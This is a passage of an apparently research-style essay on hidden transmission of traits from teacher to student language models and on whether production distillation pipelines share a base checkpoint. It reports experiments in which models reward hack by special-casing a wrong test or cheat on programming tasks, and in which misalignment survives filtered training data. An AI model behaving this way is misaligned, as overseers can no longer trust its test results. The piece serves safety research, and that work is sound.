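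A likely reason for the missing same-model advantage is that the preference is plainly visible in the teacher's probabilities. In Pythia-160M, tokens related to the animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's.

Tang and colleagues trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, first with animal names included and then with 43 animal-name tokens removed. Removing those tokens sharply reduced transfer between copies of Pythia-160M but didn't eliminate it. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. So nearly all of the transfer between these two different models depended on the animal-name tokens, even though no animal names appeared in the training text.

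Whether this counts as hidden transmission depends partly on the definition. The text is unrelated to the trait, so someone inspecting it would find nothing suspicious, but the teacher's probabilities are related to the trait. The removal test also has two weaknesses: it covered only one cross-model pair in one direction, and the remaining tokens may have included other words related to bears. Such tokens could matter, because in Madl's experiment the probabilities of "eight" and "nine" taught a student to prefer "seven".

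### Good teachers can be poor students

The amount of transfer between two models can change considerably when they swap teacher and student roles. With on-policy distillation, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights and acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues saw similar asymmetries with number lists, even between models of the same size and architecture. Among the OLMo models, the one pretrained on C4, a web collection, was a comparatively strong teacher, and the one pretrained on Dolma 1.7 was a comparatively strong student.

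To study the two abilities separately, the researchers took 13 checkpoints from the second half of Pythia-160M's pretraining and used each as a teacher for all 13, including itself. Early checkpoints transferred little of the preference to themselves through number lists, although their teachers had learned it almost perfectly. The checkpoint at step 85,000 was a better teacher than student, since its number lists had a larger effect on later checkpoints than on the checkpoint itself.

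A simple formula describes most of this grid. If *M*<sub>ts</sub> is the transfer from teacher checkpoint *t* to student checkpoint *s*, then

*M*<sub>ts</sub> ≈ *a*<sub>t</sub>*b*<sub>s</sub> + *c* · exp(−|*t* − *s*|/*L*)

Here *a*<sub>t</sub> measures how well checkpoint *t* teaches, and *b*<sub>s</sub> measures how readily checkpoint *s* learns. The last term increases the prediction for checkpoints close together in pretraining, and *L* sets how quickly this effect fades with distance. Across 13 such grids, covering several Pythia models and animals, the formula explained 95–98% of the variation, compared with 85–97% for the product *a*<sub>t</sub>*b*<sub>s</sub> alone. The full formula also fitted three of the four OLMo models tested.

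Within one pretraining run, then, transmission depends more on how well one checkpoint teaches and the other learns than on how close together they are. The formula can't be used to estimate how much transmission is lost between separate runs, because all the checkpoints in a grid came from the same run.

With on-policy distillation, both abilities appeared much earlier in the 143,000 steps of pretraining. Models became able to teach the bear preference between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and to learn it between steps 2,000 and 4,000. In all 33 grids, teachers from step 2,000 passed the preference to later students, but later teachers passed almost none of it to students from step 2,000.

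If a developer tests for safety by training a copy of the teacher on the teacher's outputs and sees no change, the data may still be harmful. The copy may be a poor student, and another model could pick up the trait from the same data.

### How much do the random seeds matter?

A small experiment with five PolyPythia models of 410 million weights also found no same-seed advantage. The models' seeds gave them different random starting weights and data orders. The experiment tested all 25 teacher-student pairings, including the five in which both models had the same seed. The training data consisted of pairs of existing answers to ordinary questions, and the student was trained to prefer whichever answer gained more probability when a steering vector pushed the teacher toward entertainment topics. Transfer was largely confined to two of the five seeds, whose models could both teach the trait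 and learn it.

This is weak evidence about number lists, because it covered one trait and used ordinary prose, which can contain traces of a topic that any model might pick up. But it fits Tang and colleagues' finding that some models are better teachers or students than others.

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) studied the link between numbers and animals more directly, without a teacher. They generated lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated whether training on each number in each list would make a model more or less likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists but left some of the numbers out of the loss.

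Llama-3.2-1B originally named elephants in 17% of answers. After training on random numbers that ignored the 27% most unfavourable to elephants, it named them in 80%. Ignoring the most favourable numbers instead reduced the rate to almost zero, and ignoring numbers at random left it close to 17%. So a model can acquire a strong preference from random numbers if someone chooses which ones it learns from.

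The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between models trained with the same recipe but a different seed or data order. The researchers got the 80% result by scoring the numbers with a model that had already trained on the full set of random lists. When they scored them with the original Llama model instead, the elephant rate rose to only about 25–28%.

These results are preliminary, and Long and Paulo say they are unsure why the method works. But the results suggest a reason for the weak transfer between separately pretrained models. If the number 384 pushes one model toward elephants but has little or the opposite effect on another, most of the signal will be lost. Partial overlap between the two models' associations could still explain the small gains that Tang and colleagues found.

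### Do the results apply to larger models?

Most of Tang and colleagues' detailed evidence comes from base models with 160 million weights, and number lists may carry the signal more simply in models this small. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the numbers in the lists with independent random draws that matched only how often each number had come first in the biased teacher's replies. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer between copies of the same Pythia model, but only 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier studies of larger chat models, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the effect. The Pythia results may therefore not apply well to models in which the arrangement of the numbers matters more.

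Feng and colleagues tested transfer between chat models by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student's cat answers rose from 0 in 1,000 to a few percent, while the Qwen student's reached 57–80%, depending on the settings. They ran each setting only once, but repeated runs on 200,000 lists showed the same gap. Blank and colleagues had used only about 10,000 lists in their main experiments, so too little data could partly explain why they found no transfer between Qwen and Olmo.

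The length of training is another concern. In Pythia, transfer between copies of the same model usually peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the data, but average transfer between different models was still rising after 20. In a separate test of 20-pass training on copies of Pythia-160M, students that acquired the trait became so much worse at predicting ordinary text that developers would not want them. Their cross-entropy rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats, which multiplies perplexity (a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token) by about 3 to 55.

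This damage probably doesn't explain cross-model transfer as a whole. Control students deteriorated in a similar way without acquiring the preference, and transfer was already detectable after much shorter training. The procedure barely affected OLMo's language ability, yet preferences still transferred between different OLMo models. Long training does, however, make the size of the Pythia gains an unreliable prediction for commercial models.

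Stopping training earlier would rarely change which student was ahead. In each comparison, Tang and colleagues trained two students on the same number lists, one built on the teacher's base model and the other on a different model, and measured both throughout training. The student that shared the teacher's base model was ahead at every measured point in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and in all 15 OLMo comparisons.

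Finally, Tang and colleagues studied only preferences for animals, trees and colours. A student can display such a preference by raising the probability of a single word. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested a skill instead. They trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer 11,000 everyday requests unrelated to counting. Training a student built on the same base model on those answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. The experiment does not show whether such a skill would also pass between separately pretrained models.

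### What the condition means for text and for probabilities

A shared pretrained checkpoint no longer looks strictly necessary for a trait to pass to a student that trains on text, but it does look like the main influence on how much passes. A developer who trains on 10,000 filtered number lists from an unrelated model has little reason to expect a measurable change. The risk is harder to dismiss with millions of examples, because Feng and colleagues found that a larger dataset could make a small cross-family effect visible. Number lists are also unusually restrictive. Ordinary answers can contain faint but meaningful traces of a trait, and a student can learn from those without sharing the teacher's starting checkpoint.

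For students trained on a teacher's full probabilities, a shared checkpoint isn't necessary for a trait to transfer and doesn't consistently help, at least in small models with compatible tokenizers. Whether the training loss includes the words that express the trait matters more. The starting point may matter again once those words are removed. In Tang and colleagues' removal test, some transfer survived between copies of one model and almost none between two different models. But those words are much easier to list for a preference about bears than for a tendency to deceive people or cheat on tasks. A developer who trains on a teacher's full probabilities therefore shouldn't rely on separate pretraining as a safeguard.

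## Does training a model on its own filtered outputs meet the condition?

Training a model on its own filtered outputs nearly always meets the condition, but this matters only if the teacher has a trait that the student lacks. When a model trains on its own answers, the teacher and student have identical weights. If they also had the same prompts, there is no difference to transmit. But developers often introduce one. They put the model through reinforcement learning or give it extra instructions, then use its answers to train an earlier checkpoint or a copy without the instructions.

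### How rejection-sampling fine-tuning works

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer samples several answers to each prompt, checks them, and fine-tunes a model on the ones that pass. The check might compare the final answer with a known solution, run the model's code against tests, or use a reward model, which is trained to predict how good people would find an answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the last step as fine-tuning the starting checkpoint, which also generated the answers. It adds that the literature documents the details poorly, so outsiders often can't tell which checkpoint a developer used.

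*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an early version of this method. The researchers gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, about ten worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and had it write reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned GPT-J on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. GPT-J eventually scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, about the same as a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

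To avoid overfitting, Zelikman and colleagues restarted each round of training from the original GPT-J. From the second round on, the teacher was therefore a fine-tuned GPT-J and the student was the original. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. They removed the hint before training, so the student learned to write that reasoning without it.

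Meta used the method on a much larger scale. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt from its latest chat model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. For programming questions, Meta added system prompts that got the model to write more comments and clearer variable names. If a developer leaves such a prompt out of the training examples, the student learns to behave that way without being prompted.

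*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls the method standard for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The paper's variant also keeps failed attempts, but a second model marks the mistaken steps and the student doesn't train on those.

Calling a method "rejection sampling" doesn't guarantee that the teacher and student are related. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used rejection sampling only with its largest chat model, which has 70 billion weights, and then fine-tuned the smaller models on that model's answers. *Marathoner* (2026) has a stage called "rejection sampling finetuning" in which a separate teacher, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 tasks with three agent programs. The student trained on the 40,820 successful attempts.

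### When there is nothing to transmit

Suppose the model that wrote the answers is also the one that trains on them, with the same prompts. Write *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) for the probability that it gives answer *x*, and *P*(θ) for its pass rate, the total probability of all the answers that pass the check. Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the kept answers. Averaged over many samples, the first step is in the direction

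Σ<sub>*x* passes</sub> [*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) / *P*(θ)] · ∇log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) = ∇*P*(θ) / *P*(θ) = ∇log *P*(θ)

This is the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. Without a filter, every answer passes, so *P*(θ) is always 1 and the gradient is zero, since the model already imitates itself perfectly. Zelikman and colleagues similarly describe their method as an approximation to reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

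A trait can still become more common if answers that show it pass the check more often than others. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers contain a boast, and 60% of the boastful answers pass but only 40% of the others do. The filter keeps 6 boastful answers and 36 others, so the share of boasts rises from 10% to about 14%. If both kinds passed at the same rate, the share would stay at 10%. The filter causes the increase in boasts without any hidden signal from a teacher.

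*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes a recent case of this kind. An agent attempts each task several times, and the developer keeps up to eight attempts that completed the task without breaking a rule, then trains the same agent on them. The control students in the owl experiment were similar, because they trained on number lists that the original model generated without the owl instruction.

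This doesn't make self-training safe. If a model already cheats on tests, it will probably keep cheating after training on its own answers unless the filter catches the cheating, though self-training would not be the source of that trait.

When another model writes the answers, the terms in the sum generally do not cancel, even without a filter, because the student's gradients are weighted by the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher is a further-trained version of the student, this is the situation in Cloud and colleagues' theorem, with the student at θ<sub>0</sub> and the teacher at θ<sub>0</sub> + Δ.

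### DeepSeek-R1 and the restart from the base model

The clearest example in a major model is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes three separate training runs from one pretrained checkpoint, DeepSeek-V3-Base:

```
DeepSeek-V3-Base
 ├─ reinforcement learning → R1-Zero
 │     (source of several thousand examples)
 ├─ fine-tuning on those examples → Dev1
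 │     → reinforcement learning → Dev2
 │     (source of about 600,000 samples)
 └─ fine-tuning on those samples and
       about 200,000 others → Dev3
       → reinforcement learning → R1
```

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions and had human annotators and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 help rewrite them in a more natural style. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the results and applied reinforcement learning, which produced the checkpoint Dev2.

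DeepSeek then used rejection sampling, generating several answers per prompt from this checkpoint and keeping only the correct ones. It checked some answers with fixed rules and others by having DeepSeek-V3 compare them with a reference solution. It also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 samples, mostly mathematics and programming. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, for a total of 804,745.

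DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base, not Dev2, on the combined data. The shared-initialization condition clearly holds for the 600,000 reasoning samples, because the teacher was V3-Base after some fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the student was V3-Base itself.

It is less clear whether the other 200,000 samples meet the condition. DeepSeek-V3, which is also built on V3-Base, wrote the reasoning for some of them. But DeepSeek took others from the dataset it had used to fine-tune V3, and these may not have come from V3 or a related model. DeepSeek later used the whole collection to train students based on Qwen and Llama, whose pretrained checkpoints differ from V3-Base.

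The filtered samples carried much of what the teacher had learned. V3-Base solved 15.6% of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of R1-Zero's training, and Dev2 solved 74.0%. After fine-tuning alone, the fresh copy of V3-Base solved 78.1%. That transfer was intended and needs no hidden signal, since the reasoning is in the text. But if reinforcement learning had also given Dev2 a bad habit that slightly changed the wording of its correct answers, those changes would have been in the same data.

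The results on hidden transmission give a reason to doubt that a restart removes such habits, even though the new model begins with weights that reinforcement learning never touched and trains only on approved answers. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes the same plan for a model meant for robots and other physical agents. A model that has been through reinforcement learning makes four attempts at each question, filters select the good ones, and these are used to retrain what the paper calls the "clean pre-training checkpoint".

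None of this establishes that R1 or any similar model acquired a hidden trait. Developers usually train all the weights at this stage. In the number-list experiments, doing so passed on traits much less readily than LoRA did unless there was far more data, but developers do have far more. DeepSeek's samples average about 5,355 tokens each, and one pass through them covers 4.3 billion tokens, while the students in the original owl experiment trained on 10,000 short lists. A direct test would fine-tune a second copy of the base model on a trait-free teacher's answers to the same prompts and compare the two students.

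### Self-distillation with extra context

A model can also teach itself with the same weights in both roles. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In on-policy context distillation, the teacher is given extra material that the student does not get, such as past solutions or a carefully written prompt. On-policy self-distillation uses the same underlying model as teacher and student, and the teacher's extra material is usually the correct solution. Because both methods are on-policy, the student generates the training text.

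Suppose the student is partway through a mathematics problem. The developer gives the text so far to a copy of the model that can also see the solution, and trains the student to match the copy's next-token probabilities. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the loss at each position is

Σ<sub>*v*</sub> min( *p*<sub>T</sub>(*v*) · log [*p*<sub>T</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*)], 0.05 )

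Here *p*<sub>T</sub> is the model's probability for token *v* with the hint, and *p*<sub>S</sub> is its probability without it. This is the usual measure of mismatch in logit distillation, except that each token's contribution is capped at 0.05.

The cap limits large differences but has no effect on small ones. If the hint raises the probability of the correct next step from 10% to 90%, that token would contribute about 1.98 without the cap. If the hint raises the probability of the number 384 from 2% to 4%, that token contributes only 0.028, which the cap doesn't change. So the cap keeps a few obvious tokens from dominating training, but it would do little to stop a faint bias spread over many tokens.

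This arrangement meets the shared-initialization condition as fully as the owl experiment did, where the teacher also differed from the student only in its prompt. In some versions the teacher copy stays fixed while the student trains, so the two gradually diverge. The baseline method in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026), for example, uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher and gives it a complete reference solution. The paper's alternatives give the teacher more abstract guidance, without the explicit solution steps.

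Whether an unwanted trait could pass depends on what the extra material does to the model. A correct solution is less obviously risky than an instruction to love owls, but it can change more than the model's knowledge of the answer. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* points to control experiments that separate information about the problem from the teacher's general reaction to extra context. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) found that changing the student's training texts could reverse the effect of the same reference material, in both model families it tested.

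The risk seems greater when the context is a record of behaviour. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* builds the teacher's context from the agent's current attempt and accumulated experience, and updates it throughout training. If that record included successful shortcuts, the teacher's probabilities could favour shortcuts even on tasks where the student's text showed none. This extrapolates from the owl experiments, which used a prompted teacher but trained the student on text.

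### Do bad traits survive the filter?

Cloud and colleagues ran an experiment close to the R1 pipeline, in which a teacher passed misalignment to a student through correct, filtered mathematics solutions. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made the teacher broadly misaligned, and the student was a fresh copy of the model from before that fine-tuning. Control students trained on solutions from aligned teachers did not become misaligned.

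The controls show that training on step-by-step solutions was not enough to cause the change. They don't completely rule out that the text carried semantic traces of the trait, which any model could learn from. Written reasoning can express an attitude in many more ways than a list of numbers can, and a filter could miss a slightly careless or hostile style. Testing a student with a different base model would help separate this explanation from transmission that depends on shared initialization, but the cross-model tests that Cloud and colleagues report used number lists.

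Later experiments show how much the choice of training text matters. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct teachers on harmful answers about medicine or sport. The teachers then answered harmless prompts on a wide range of topics, and another model removed answers that seemed misaligned. A student that started from the original Llama and trained on the remaining answers gave harmful but coherent answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the teachers and 6.7% for the original model.

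When the same teachers solved mathematics problems, the rate in students was 25.6%, even though the mathematics set was about six times as large. A semantic explanation is plausible for much of the larger effect from advice, because filtered advice can still be slightly bad. That explanation is harder to apply to the mathematics result, but the comparison there is with an untrained model, so fine-tuning on mathematics may itself account for some of the increase.

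Askin and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation from a misaligned teacher. Before each update, they removed the student's misaligned answers, which made up 15–20% of the total. The students still became as misaligned as those trained without the filter. Filtering may fail in self-distillation for the same reason: removing some of the student's text doesn't change the teacher's scores on the rest.

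*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post, reports the closest test of the prompted case. It studies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The experiment gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had one wrong test, so the model could pass every test only by writing special code for the wrong one. A system prompt encouraged this, and the model did it in 28% of its answers.

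The researchers then built a training set with no such answers. They sampled up to ten answers per problem to find honest ones, filtered the results with another model, and checked many by hand. The final set had only 146 examples. They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these answers with the original system prompt still in place, and its rate of hacking fell, as expected from the calculation above. They trained another copy on the answers without that prompt, and it hacked more often than before, even though every final answer in its training data was honest.

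Visible content in the training set explains much of this effect. Half of the reasoning mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Without the system prompt, these examples taught the student to think about beating the tests when nobody had asked it to.

The researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data. The rate of hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked often before training. But in every model, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it. The researchers concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal, though a hidden signal could explain why it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the data. One way to test for such a signal would be to train on the final code without the reasoning, as a commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect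 Labels* suggested.

Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking is closer to commercial practice because it used the company's own training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) explain in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and then applied reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat later behaved badly in unrelated tests. Askin and colleagues cite the study as finding that filtering out the episodes with cheating did not remove the later misalignment.

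They count this as a case of hidden transmission, but the meaning of the text could explain it here too. A model can consider cheating at length and then solve the task honestly. A filter that looks for cheating would keep that episode, including the reasoning, just as the filter for GPT-4o-mini did. The result is strong evidence against relying on such filters, whatever carries the trait, but weaker evidence that shared initialization was responsible.

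The first half of Anthropic's finding, that learning to cheat makes a model misaligned more generally, has mixed support. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the training with open models but did not test the filter. Their models usually learned to cheat, but did not consistently become misaligned. In the Olmo models that learned about the cheats from documents, overall misalignment rates ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, and a single test accounted for most of the increase. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a clearer replication in a simpler environment, with four or five training runs per condition. A teacher that has learned to cheat may therefore have a broader trait to pass on, but developers can't assume it does.

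## Do specialist models that teach a generalist share its base?

When developers name the starting points of both the specialists and the generalist, all of these models descend from the same pretrained checkpoint. Some developers name only one starting point, or neither.

Developers train specialists because teaching one model everything at once has a drawback. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from NVIDIA, explains that when reinforcement learning mixes many kinds of task, each batch contains only a few examples of each kind, which dilutes the training signal for that kind. Training separate copies of the model for tasks such as mathematics, web search and office work avoids this, but the developer then has ten models, and users want a single model.

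Developers can combine specialist models with the least compute by averaging their weights. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026), this often improves performance in one domain but worsens it in another. So developers use the specialists as teachers instead, in one of two ways.

In the first method, the specialists write answers in their own domains and the generalist fine-tunes on them. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with several teachers, and DeepSeek-R1's restart from its base model was close to a one-teacher version. The Korean company Upstage objects in its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that a student trained only on expert text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which accumulate once it generates its own text.

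The second way is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student answers a coding problem, for example, and the coding specialist scores every token of the answer. This became common practice in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that largely follows the one for DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, but replaces a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialists. NVIDIA adopted the method for Nemotron 3 Ultra and kept it for a smaller successor, which *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes. In July, Upstage cited DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi for earlier recipes of this kind.

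### What the student minimizes

DeepSeek gives the training loss as

L(θ) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> · D<sub>KL</sub>( π<sub>θ</sub> ‖ π<sub>E<sub>*i*</sub></sub> )

Here θ denotes the student's weights and π<sub>θ</sub> the probabilities the student assigns. The sum runs over the specialists, where π<sub>E<sub>*i*</sub></sub> denotes the probabilities specialist *i* assigns and *w*<sub>i</sub> is a weight reflecting that specialist's importance. In practice the student learns from whichever specialist fits the task. Upstage sends each prompt to exactly one specialist.

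D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from before with the roles of the two models swapped. At one position in a text the student has written, it equals

Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*) · log [ *p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>T</sub>(*v*) ]

Ordinary logit distillation weights the mismatch on each token by the teacher's probability, *p*<sub>T</sub>. This "reverse" version weights it by the student's probability instead. Suppose the student gives a token a 10% probability and the specialist gives it 0.1%. That token adds 0.1 × log(100), or about 0.46, to the loss. If the student gives it 0.1% and the specialist 10%, it adds only about −0.005. The student therefore learns quickly to stop writing things the specialist would not write, but learns slowly, if at all, to write things it has never written.

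Developers compute this in two ways. DeepSeek and Upstage compute the full sum over the vocabulary, which in DeepSeek's case has more than 100,000 tokens. NVIDIA and Thinking Machines score only the token the student wrote. Both methods push the student in the same direction on average, but a score from one token is noisier, and DeepSeek says the noise often makes training unstable. NVIDIA tried matching the full probabilities in preliminary experiments and got worse results on some agent tasks, possibly because a specialist's probabilities become unreliable on text it would never have produced. Upstage argues instead that the full sum is most useful on that kind of text, and the disagreement is unresolved.

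For hidden transmission, the full sum passes on more at each position, but single-token scores are far from safe, as the experiments below show.

### Where teachers and students start

The table covers five production models. "Not named" means that the report's definition of the distillation method leaves the checkpoint out.

| Report | Student starts from | Teachers start from | Teachers | Signal |
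|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | not named | the base model | more than ten | full vocabulary |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | its own checkpoint after general fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | the base model, the fine-tuned checkpoint or the student, depending on the teacher; some not named | more than ten | sampled tokens |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (Super only) | step 120 of reinforcement learning | the same checkpoint | six, plus a frozen copy of the student | sampled tokens |
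| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | not named; apparently the general model after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | apparently the same general model | twelve | full vocabulary |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | not named | not named | five | reverse divergence, with a weight for each token |

Nemotron 3.5 Super is the clearest case. NVIDIA states that the student is "the same checkpoint the teachers were branched from", so the models share pretraining, fine-tuning and 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The account has two small gaps. NVIDIA doesn't name a starting checkpoint in the section on the teacher for chat and human preferences, and the teacher for visual reasoning began from "an existing multimodal RLVR checkpoint" (RLVR is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers), which may or may not be the same one.

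Nemotron 3 Ultra is more of a mixture. Among the teachers whose origins NVIDIA gives precisely, the family tree looks like this:

```
Nemotron 3 Ultra Base
 ├─ separate fine-tuning on agent data
 │     → reinforcement learning → software teacher
 └─ general fine-tuning
      ├─ office-work teacher
      └─ reinforcement learning → STUDENT
           ├─ instruction-following teacher
           └─ science and reasoning teacher
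                 └─ competitive-coding teacher
```

All of these teachers share a pretrained checkpoint with the student. The software teacher shares no training with the student after that checkpoint, while the instruction-following teacher is the student with more training.

DeepSeek's specialists resemble the software teacher. DeepSeek started each one from the base model, fine-tuned it separately on one domain, and then trained it separately with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek doesn't name the student's starting checkpoint, but the plausible candidates are the base model or something fine-tuned from it, and either would meet the condition.

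The main uncertainty about DeepSeek-V4 is whether its smaller model, Flash, had its own specialists. DeepSeek pretrained Flash, which has 284 billion weights, separately from the larger model, Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. It describes the specialists for both models together, without saying which model they were built on. Both models meet the condition if Flash had its own specialists, but Flash doesn't if it learned from specialists built on Pro.

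There is only weak evidence that KAT-Coder-V2.5's experts share a base. The KwaiKAT Team discusses averaging the experts' weights, or adding up their changes from a common starting model, as alternatives to distillation. These methods generally make sense only for models with a common ancestor. But the team is describing what others do, so the discussion doesn't disclose whether its own experts share a base.

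### What a common checkpoint does to the scores

The calculation for one small training step carries over to on-policy distillation, and it comes out slightly stronger. Suppose a specialist branched from the student's current weights and its extra training moved it by a small change Δ. Take one token that the student has written, and let *g* be the gradient of the student's log-probability for that token. The specialist's log-probability is then higher than the student's by about *g* · Δ, and this difference is the token's score. Training multiplies the score by *g* and by a step size α, so the student moves by

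α (*g* · Δ) *g*

The inner product of this move with the specialist's own change is

α (*g* · Δ)²

Because a square can't be negative, every token the specialist scores, to a first approximation, either moves the student toward the specialist or has no effect. Deleting suspicious passages from the student's text removes some of these small moves but can't reverse the rest.

The argument has the same limits as the original calculation. It applies best to Nemotron 3.5 Super's agent, reasoning and video specialists, because they branched directly from the student. The software teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra fits much less well, because it and the student had moved in different directions during separate fine-tuning.

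Suppose a student learns from two specialists, and the coding specialist has a bad habit that the mathematics specialist doesn't. The coding specialist's scores push the student toward the habit on coding prompts. If the habit then also changes how the student writes about mathematics, the mathematics specialist's scores push the student away from the habit. How much of the habit the student keeps depends on how many prompts each specialist handles and how far the habit spreads from coding to mathematics. If both specialists have the habit, perhaps because they trained with similar rewards, their scores tend to push in the same direction.

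NVIDIA's pipeline for Nemotron 3.5 Super deliberately pulls the student back toward its earlier behavior. It sends 5% of prompts in the first stage and 10% in the second to a frozen copy of the student from the start of that stage, which counteracts change on those prompts. In the second stage, NVIDIA also replaces each specialist's probabilities with a blend of one part specialist to four parts student. In the running example, the specialist gives 384 a probability of 4% and the student gives it 2%, so the blend gives it 2.4% and the score falls from 0.69 to 0.18. NVIDIA uses the blend for stability, but it also weakens faint preferences to roughly a quarter of their strength. Longer training could make up the difference.

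Repeating the process could also preserve an unwanted trait. NVIDIA distilled Nemotron 3 Ultra twice and built some of the second-round teachers from the first-round student. If that student had picked up an unwanted trait, those teachers would have started with it too. A score is zero wherever teacher and student agree, so those teachers would do nothing to remove the trait unless their own further training had happened to remove it.

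### Why engineers want teacher and student close together

None of these developers gives hidden transmission as a reason for choosing a starting point. They care whether the specialists' skills reach the student, and NVIDIA found that a shared base wasn't enough for that. Its teams had developed the teachers and the student for Nemotron 3 Ultra in parallel, often with different fine-tuning data, and combining such teachers directly gave disappointing results.

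NVIDIA's explanation is that different fine-tuning data gave the models different styles of reasoning. The student then wrote text that the teacher would rarely have written, so the teacher's scores on it were a poor guide. To fix this, before distillation NVIDIA lightly fine-tuned the student on the kind of data the teacher had trained on. The table shows the scores with and without this warm-up.

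| Test | Student before | Distilled without warm-up | Distilled with warm-up | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (GDPval) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Difficult web searches (BrowseComp) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Expert exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

On office tasks, distillation closed 31% of the gap between student and teacher without the warm-up and 86% with it. On web searches, the figures were 10% and 67%. All the models in this comparison started from the same base, so the difference comes from how closely their later training matched.

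The exam questions are an exception, because the student gained little from the science and reasoning teacher even though that teacher started from the student itself. NVIDIA attributes the teacher's advantage to its training on 40 billion tokens of new generated text, about 37 billion of them from DeepSeek-V4 models. Some of the teacher's solutions used lines of reasoning that the student almost never produced, and a teacher that only scores the student's attempts can't demonstrate reasoning that is missing from them.

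A specialist can pass on a new way of solving physics problems only if the student first happens to try it. A faint trait may not face this obstacle, because the specialist can pass on a slight preference among words the student already uses just by scoring those words. So poor transfer of a skill is weak evidence that an unwanted habit also didn't transfer.

The science teacher was also trained on text from DeepSeek's model, which belongs to a different family. A hidden trait in DeepSeek's model would first have to reach the science teacher through that text, and the effect is usually weak between families. If the trait did reach the teacher, the teacher could then pass it on to a student that shares everything with it except that last stage of training.

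NVIDIA's discussion of Nemotron 3 Ultra includes two ideas the company had no time to test. The first is to give the teachers and the student the same fine-tuning before the teachers specialize. The second is to fine-tune the student on data the specialists generate, then distill on-policy. NVIDIA later took an approach close to the first for Nemotron 3.5 Super, branching most of the teachers from the student after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

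The KwaiKAT Team handles the distance between teacher and student differently. In long agent tasks, the student's text can drift away from anything the teacher would write, so the team gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 that accounts for the drift. DeepSeek mentions no warm-up, although it fine-tuned each specialist separately, starting from the base model. Starting teacher and student from a common checkpoint is a simple way to manage this distance, and it also guarantees that they use the same vocabulary. Engineers therefore have good reasons to choose a common checkpoint even if they have never heard of hidden transmission, which researchers first observed in models that shared one.

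### What could a specialist pass on?

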